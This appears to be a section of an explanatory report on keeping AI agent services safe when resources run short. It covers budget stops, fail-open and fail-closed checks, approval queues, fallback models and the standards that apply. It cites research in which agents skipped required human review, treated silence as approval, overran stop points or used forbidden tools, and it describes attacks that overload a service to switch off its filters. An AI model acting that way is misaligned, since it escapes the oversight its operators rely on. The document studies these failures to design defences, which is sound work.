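One possible remedy is to hide the pressure from the part of the agent that plans. When Jiang and Tang did this, the share of rule checks that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed under high pressure rose from 47% to 56%, but GPT-4o hardly improved. However, an agent that doesn't know its budget is running out can't prepare to stop. A neutral message such as "Finish the current record and write the handover note" gives the agent the instruction it needs without dramatising the shortage.

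### Who should decide when to stop?

The strongest reason to impose a hard stop from outside the agent is that agents judge their own budgets badly. A limit in separate software also works when the agent is stuck or reasoning badly, and it protects other agents that share the same quota. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment for AI research agents, uses this kind of limit. The agent can see its balance but can't exceed it, because the environment's services check it before each call. When the budget is gone, they refuse anything that costs money and stop any training run in progress.

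A hard stop can also waste most of the work an agent has done, as in the eight runs that delivered nothing. It may come after the agent sends a record but before it receives confirmation. An agent that plans its own stop can finish the record, check the result and explain what is uncertain. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) therefore argues for systems that predict an agent's resource use and intervene before the budget runs out. But the agent may never begin a planned stop, or may use the extra time to carry on working.

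Software outside the agent can enforce both with two limits. In the customer example, it would block new records at 4.79 million tokens and leave only the tools for checking, saving and writing the note. At 5 million, it would end the run whatever the agent was doing. The agent could stop before the first limit if it judged the task impossible, but it couldn't change either limit. A provider that needs its GPUs back could use the same sequence, with a short warning in place of the first limit.

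The agent still needs checkpoints even with the two limits, because a crash or power cut gives no warning. A company can test its preparations by stopping the agent at random moments during a trial move, including just after it has sent a record. If a new agent can finish from the checkpoint file and the new system then contains exactly 500 customers, the stop was safe.

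## Which protections must keep working in degraded mode?

Any check around an AI service can fail, including the software that stops an agent at its token limit. Checks often share a network, a database or even a language model with the service they protect, so one overload can slow down both.

If a check can't run, the service can fail open (let the request through unchecked) or fail closed (block it). Electric locks involve the same choice in a power cut, when a fire exit should unlock but a bank vault should stay locked.

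The better choice depends on how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. Let b be the share of requests that the check would rightly block, H the harm that one of them does if it gets through, and V the loss from blocking a legitimate request. Failing closed is better if

b × H > (1 − b) × V

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, failing closed (blocking all requests while a check is off) is justified only if a harmful request does about 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one. A harmful request to a film guide won't do that much damage, but one to an agent that can transfer money might. Failing closed is easier to justify if the work can wait, because blocking a legitimate request then only delays it. It is also easier to justify once attackers notice that the check is off, because they send more harmful requests. If one request in 20 is harmful, a harmful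 request only has to do 19 times as much damage as blocking a legitimate one.

### Checks that fail open by accident

Sometimes nobody makes this choice, and the outcome depends on how the program handles errors. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026), a study of how agent programs use models' replies, describes a case in Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. An optional check has a model compare each tool call with a security policy and answer "allow", "deny" or "ask the user". But the program also allows the call if the reply is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails. Five of the six paths through this code end in approval. Two later checks would block the call if they received an error, but the first check has already turned the failure into an ordinary approval.

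Requests fail more often under overload, so this check is most likely to stop working when the model service is busiest. Fail-open handling accounted for 44% of the cases the study classified as conflicting verdicts.

*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) draws a safety principle from the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. A hazardous operation needs a permit, and the safety system withdraws the permit when a required protection becomes unavailable. Otherwise the machine could keep running without anyone noticing that the protection is missing. Similarly, an agent's tool should run only after it receives a valid approval, and a timeout or an empty reply should count as no approval. The protection should also work without the main control system, so a token limit should still stop an agent if the program that coordinates the agents crashes.

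### Six checks and their middle courses

| Check | Harm if it fails open | Harm if it fails closed |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Strangers can read private conversations or direct someone else's agent | Nobody can get in |
| Content filter | Harmful answers reach users, and hidden instructions reach agents | Everyone loses the service because of a few harmful requests |
| Human approval | An agent pays a bill or deletes files without permission | Work waits, and deadlines may pass |
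| Spending cap | A runaway agent can run up a large bill | Agents stop in mid-task although money is left |
| Rate limiter | One customer can overload the service for all the others | Customers within their limits get errors, as Codex users did on 2 June |
| Logging | Nobody can find out later what an agent did | A service that otherwise works has to stop |

New logins should fail closed, meaning the service refuses anyone it can't identify. People who have already signed in can continue if each server can verify their credentials without contacting the login system. But a stolen credential also keeps working until it expires. To limit the damage, the service can accept existing credentials for reading and chatting but require a fresh check before anyone changes a password, sends money or deletes data. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue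 from the US standards institute, similarly suggests that after too many failed login attempts, a system can limit what the user can do instead of locking them out completely.

Microsoft chose to let the content filter in its Azure OpenAI Service fail open. According to the October 2024 version of *Content filtering*, if the filter is down or too slow, the service still completes the request, without filtering. The response has the success code 200 and an error field with the message "The contents are not filtered". This lets each developer decide what to do with the unfiltered answer. A film guide could reasonably show it, while an app for children should discard it. But a program that doesn't read the error field will treat the answer as filtered. NIST sets a stricter rule for data that moves between security domains, such as from a secret network to a public one, and requires the filters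 to finish without errors.

A small filter on the developer's own server can be a backup, although it will probably miss more. If the unavailable filter normally looks for hidden instructions in web pages, the agent can keep reading pages but not act on them. It should also be unable to send data anywhere, since following a hidden instruction could leak private information.

An action that needs human approval should wait for it, however long the queue is. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which tests agents in automatically generated scenarios, describes some that acted without a required review because of a queue or pressure to finish, and others that treated delay or silence as approval. The samples are small, with seven cases of insufficient oversight, so they don't show how often this happens.

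Software outside the agent should therefore enforce the wait. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a set of rules checks every tool call before it runs and gives the agent feedback on any problem. If the agent's retries don't fix it, the software blocks the call and alerts a person, who receives the full history. Many alerts at once can overwhelm the reviewers, as requests from Waymo's cars did. An agent can reduce the queue by preparing drafts and doing reversible work while it waits. Each approval request should expire, because a purchase that made sense at 9 a.m. may no longer be sensible by 3 p.m.

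Somebody also has to decide who takes over if the first reviewer doesn't answer. In their review of agent failures, Zhou and colleagues found that existing methods generally lacked a planned sequence for this.

The later billing data arrive, the further agents can overspend a cap. If 200 agents each spend $1 a minute and the data are half an hour old, the agents can exceed the cap by $6,000. The billing system can prevent this by giving each agent a small allowance, deducted from the budget in advance. With $20 each, the agents can work for up to 20 minutes while the billing system is down, and their total spending can't exceed the cap.

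A rate limiter can fall back on a fixed limit at each server. If a customer may send 1,000 requests a minute and ten servers share the traffic, each server can accept 100 without coordinating with the others. If the traffic is uneven, some servers will refuse valid requests, but the total stays within the limit. The service should return error 503 instead of 429 for these refusals.

NIST lets each organisation choose how to respond when logging fails. CSF Tools' *AU-5* reproduces the basic rule, which is to alert staff and then take the chosen action, such as overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down or no longer keeping records. Overwriting is risky for agents because the oldest records may show how the trouble began. A stricter version, reproduced in the spacecraft-security database SPARTA, requires a full or partial shutdown or a degraded mode unless there is another way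 to log. An older edition on STIG Viewer explains that a logging failure may not justify stopping an organisation's core work, and includes the option of rejecting or delaying traffic that exceeds what the logging system can record. An agent service could first drop detailed technical records and keep a record of every action on a local disk. If that disk also fills up, agents can continue to read but should not change anything.

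### Cutting capability before protection

All of these compromises reduce what the service can do so that it can do the rest safely. An operator should do the same across the whole service, cutting capability before protection. The service can first drop extras and delay background work, then block actions that are hard to undo, then block all changes, and finally return only stored answers. The checks should keep working throughout, on capacity reserved for them.

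An overloaded service should cut capabilities before protections, partly because a missing protection may go unnoticed until someone is harmed, whereas users notice a missing capability and can wait or go elsewhere. Cutting capabilities also reduces the need for protection, since an agent that can't send emails doesn't need anyone to approve them. Switching off a check may also save little. If a filter takes 5% of the GPU time, removing it raises capacity by about 5%, while shortening answers by 8%, as BeLLMan did, could raise it by almost 9%.

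*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (2026) applies the principle strictly in a simulated chemical plant. An agent proposes new targets for the plant's ordinary controllers. Before the plant adopts them, a program simulates the next 30 minutes and checks the result against nine safety limits. If the model service times out or returns an error, the agent stops without retrying or switching to another model, and the failure is logged. Stopping is reasonable here because the ordinary controllers don't need a language model.

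Blocking everything can do serious harm when people depend on the service and nothing else takes over. A blind person may use an AI service to read a medicine label, and a clinic may use one to talk to a patient who speaks another language. Stopping in place can also be dangerous, as it was when Waymo's stopped cars delayed an ambulance.

The rule at the start of this section allows for such cases because V is very large in them. If a clinic's interpreting service loses its content filter, it should probably keep translating for signed-in staff. The filter would rarely have blocked anything harmful, and the clinicians can judge much of what they read. But the clinic should not let an agent change prescriptions while the approval system is down.

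*AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed safety system for robots controlled by language models, blocks ordinary actions when, for example, the robot's instructions have expired or the checking software has crashed. The paper acknowledges that this makes the robot less available. A separate policy with narrow conditions still allows a short list of emergency actions, which are to stop moving, release a dangerous force, return to a marked safe position or ask for human help. A similar list for a chat service might contain crisis contacts, stored safety information and a way to reach a person. The list has to stay short because people who want to avoid a check will also claim to have an emergency.

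### Fewer permissions for a weaker model

A company usually gives an agent permissions after testing it with a particular model. If a weaker model takes over in an outage, those tests don't show that the permissions are safe for it. NIST's principle of least privilege, which allows users and programs only the access they need for their tasks, supports giving the replacement less access. For example, it could read records and draft changes, but leave them for the main model or a person.

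The evidence for this is mostly indirect. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) used small Llama models in a driving task to test guardrails, which are programs that intervene when an agent is about to do something dangerous. It notes that a good guardrail has to intervene often when the agent's model is very weak. A company that switches to a weaker model should therefore expect more blocked actions and more requests for approval, when its reviewers may already be busy.

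An unchanged guardrail will let more harmful actions through if the fallback model proposes them more often than the main model does. Suppose agents take 20,000 actions a day, and the guardrail catches 90% of the harmful ones. If the main model proposes a harmful action once in 10,000, about one gets through every five days. If the fallback model does so once in 1,000, about two get through every day.

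A fallback model needs its own safety tests, with the tools, filters and long histories it will have during an outage, because models can differ a lot and capability is not a reliable guide to safety. In Kaynar and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.1-8B gave false answers almost five times as often as the much larger DeepSeek-V4. In PropensityBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro used forbidden tools far more often than o3, although both were leading models at the time. If the fallback passes the same tests as the main model, there is less reason to restrict it.

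The software that switches models should change the permissions at the same time. An instruction to be more careful is not enough, because the new model may not follow it or may lose it in the next compaction. However, the new model may still need permission to finish a step that would be dangerous to leave half done.

### When somebody causes the shortage on purpose

Attackers can deliberately exhaust a service's resources. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists this among its ten main risks for applications built on language models. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* describes attackers who make a service do so much heavy computation that it slows down or fails for everyone else. In a "denial of wallet" attack, the service may keep running, but its owner receives a ruinous bill.

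A limit on the number of requests doesn't prevent this, because requests differ so much in size. At 60 requests a minute, a user who sends 100 tokens each time uses 6,000 tokens a minute, and one who sends 100,000 each time uses 6 million. At an assumed price of $3 per million tokens, the second user costs about $26,000 a day. A faulty agent can run up the same bill without an attacker.

OWASP recommends limits on input size, quotas for each user, timeouts, caps on queued actions and monitoring for unusual use. A service can also estimate the highest possible cost of a request before it starts work:

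maximum cost = input tokens × input price + output limit × output price

A call with 70,000 input tokens at $3 per million and an output limit of 2,000 tokens at $15 per million costs at most $0.21 + $0.03 = $0.24, provided the output limit includes the model's reasoning. An agent limited to 39 such calls therefore costs at most about $9.40. The service can reserve that amount from the user's budget and release whatever is unspent when the agent finishes.

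Per-user limits are weaker against an attacker with many accounts. A cap on the whole service protects the owner's money, but an attacker who exhausts it shuts out everyone. Separate budgets for new and established accounts reduce this risk, though some genuine new users will have to wait during an attack.

OWASP also advises services to degrade gracefully under heavy load, keeping some functions running. This is sound only if the degraded mode keeps its protections. If a filter fails open under heavy load, anyone who can create that load can switch the filter off. If the service falls back to a model that is easier to manipulate, they can trigger that fallback in the same way. A check that attackers want to avoid should therefore fail closed during an overload, even if harmful requests are normally rare.

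### What the law and standards ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Most chatbots and coding agents are not in this category. *Article 15*, as reproduced by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as ways to interrupt a system's operation safely when something is abnormal. The Act therefore doesn't prescribe a fallback model or specify which checks must fail closed.

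The article also requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions, and requires the system to perform consistently. A provider that plans to use a less accurate fallback model should probably state that model's accuracy too. High-risk systems must also resist outsiders who try to alter their performance by exploiting vulnerabilities, which could include deliberately exhausting their resources.

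These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products under Annex I. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, already covers redundancy and backup plans in its guideline on robustness.

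In the United States, NIST's voluntary *AI RMF Core* (2023) asks organisations to show that an AI system "can fail safely", particularly outside the limits of its knowledge. It also asks them to decide who may switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, and to plan for failures in high-risk AI systems from other companies. That last point could give a business whose agents depend on one outside provider a reason to prepare for an outage. NIST is revising the framework.

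NIST's security catalogue is more specific but leaves the main decisions to each organisation. Open Security Architecture's *SI-17 Fail-safe Procedures* reproduces a rule requiring each organisation to list possible failures and the procedure for each, which may be to alert staff, restart the system, shut it down or do nothing. Open Security Architecture's *SC-24 Fail in Known State* adds that a failing system should end in a state chosen beforehand and preserve the information needed for a restart, much as an agent does when it saves a checkpoint.

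NIST is adapting the catalogue to AI and plans separate guidance for single agents and for groups of agents. On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) also published a draft on attacks against AI agents and possible defences. The draft is open for comment until 18 December.
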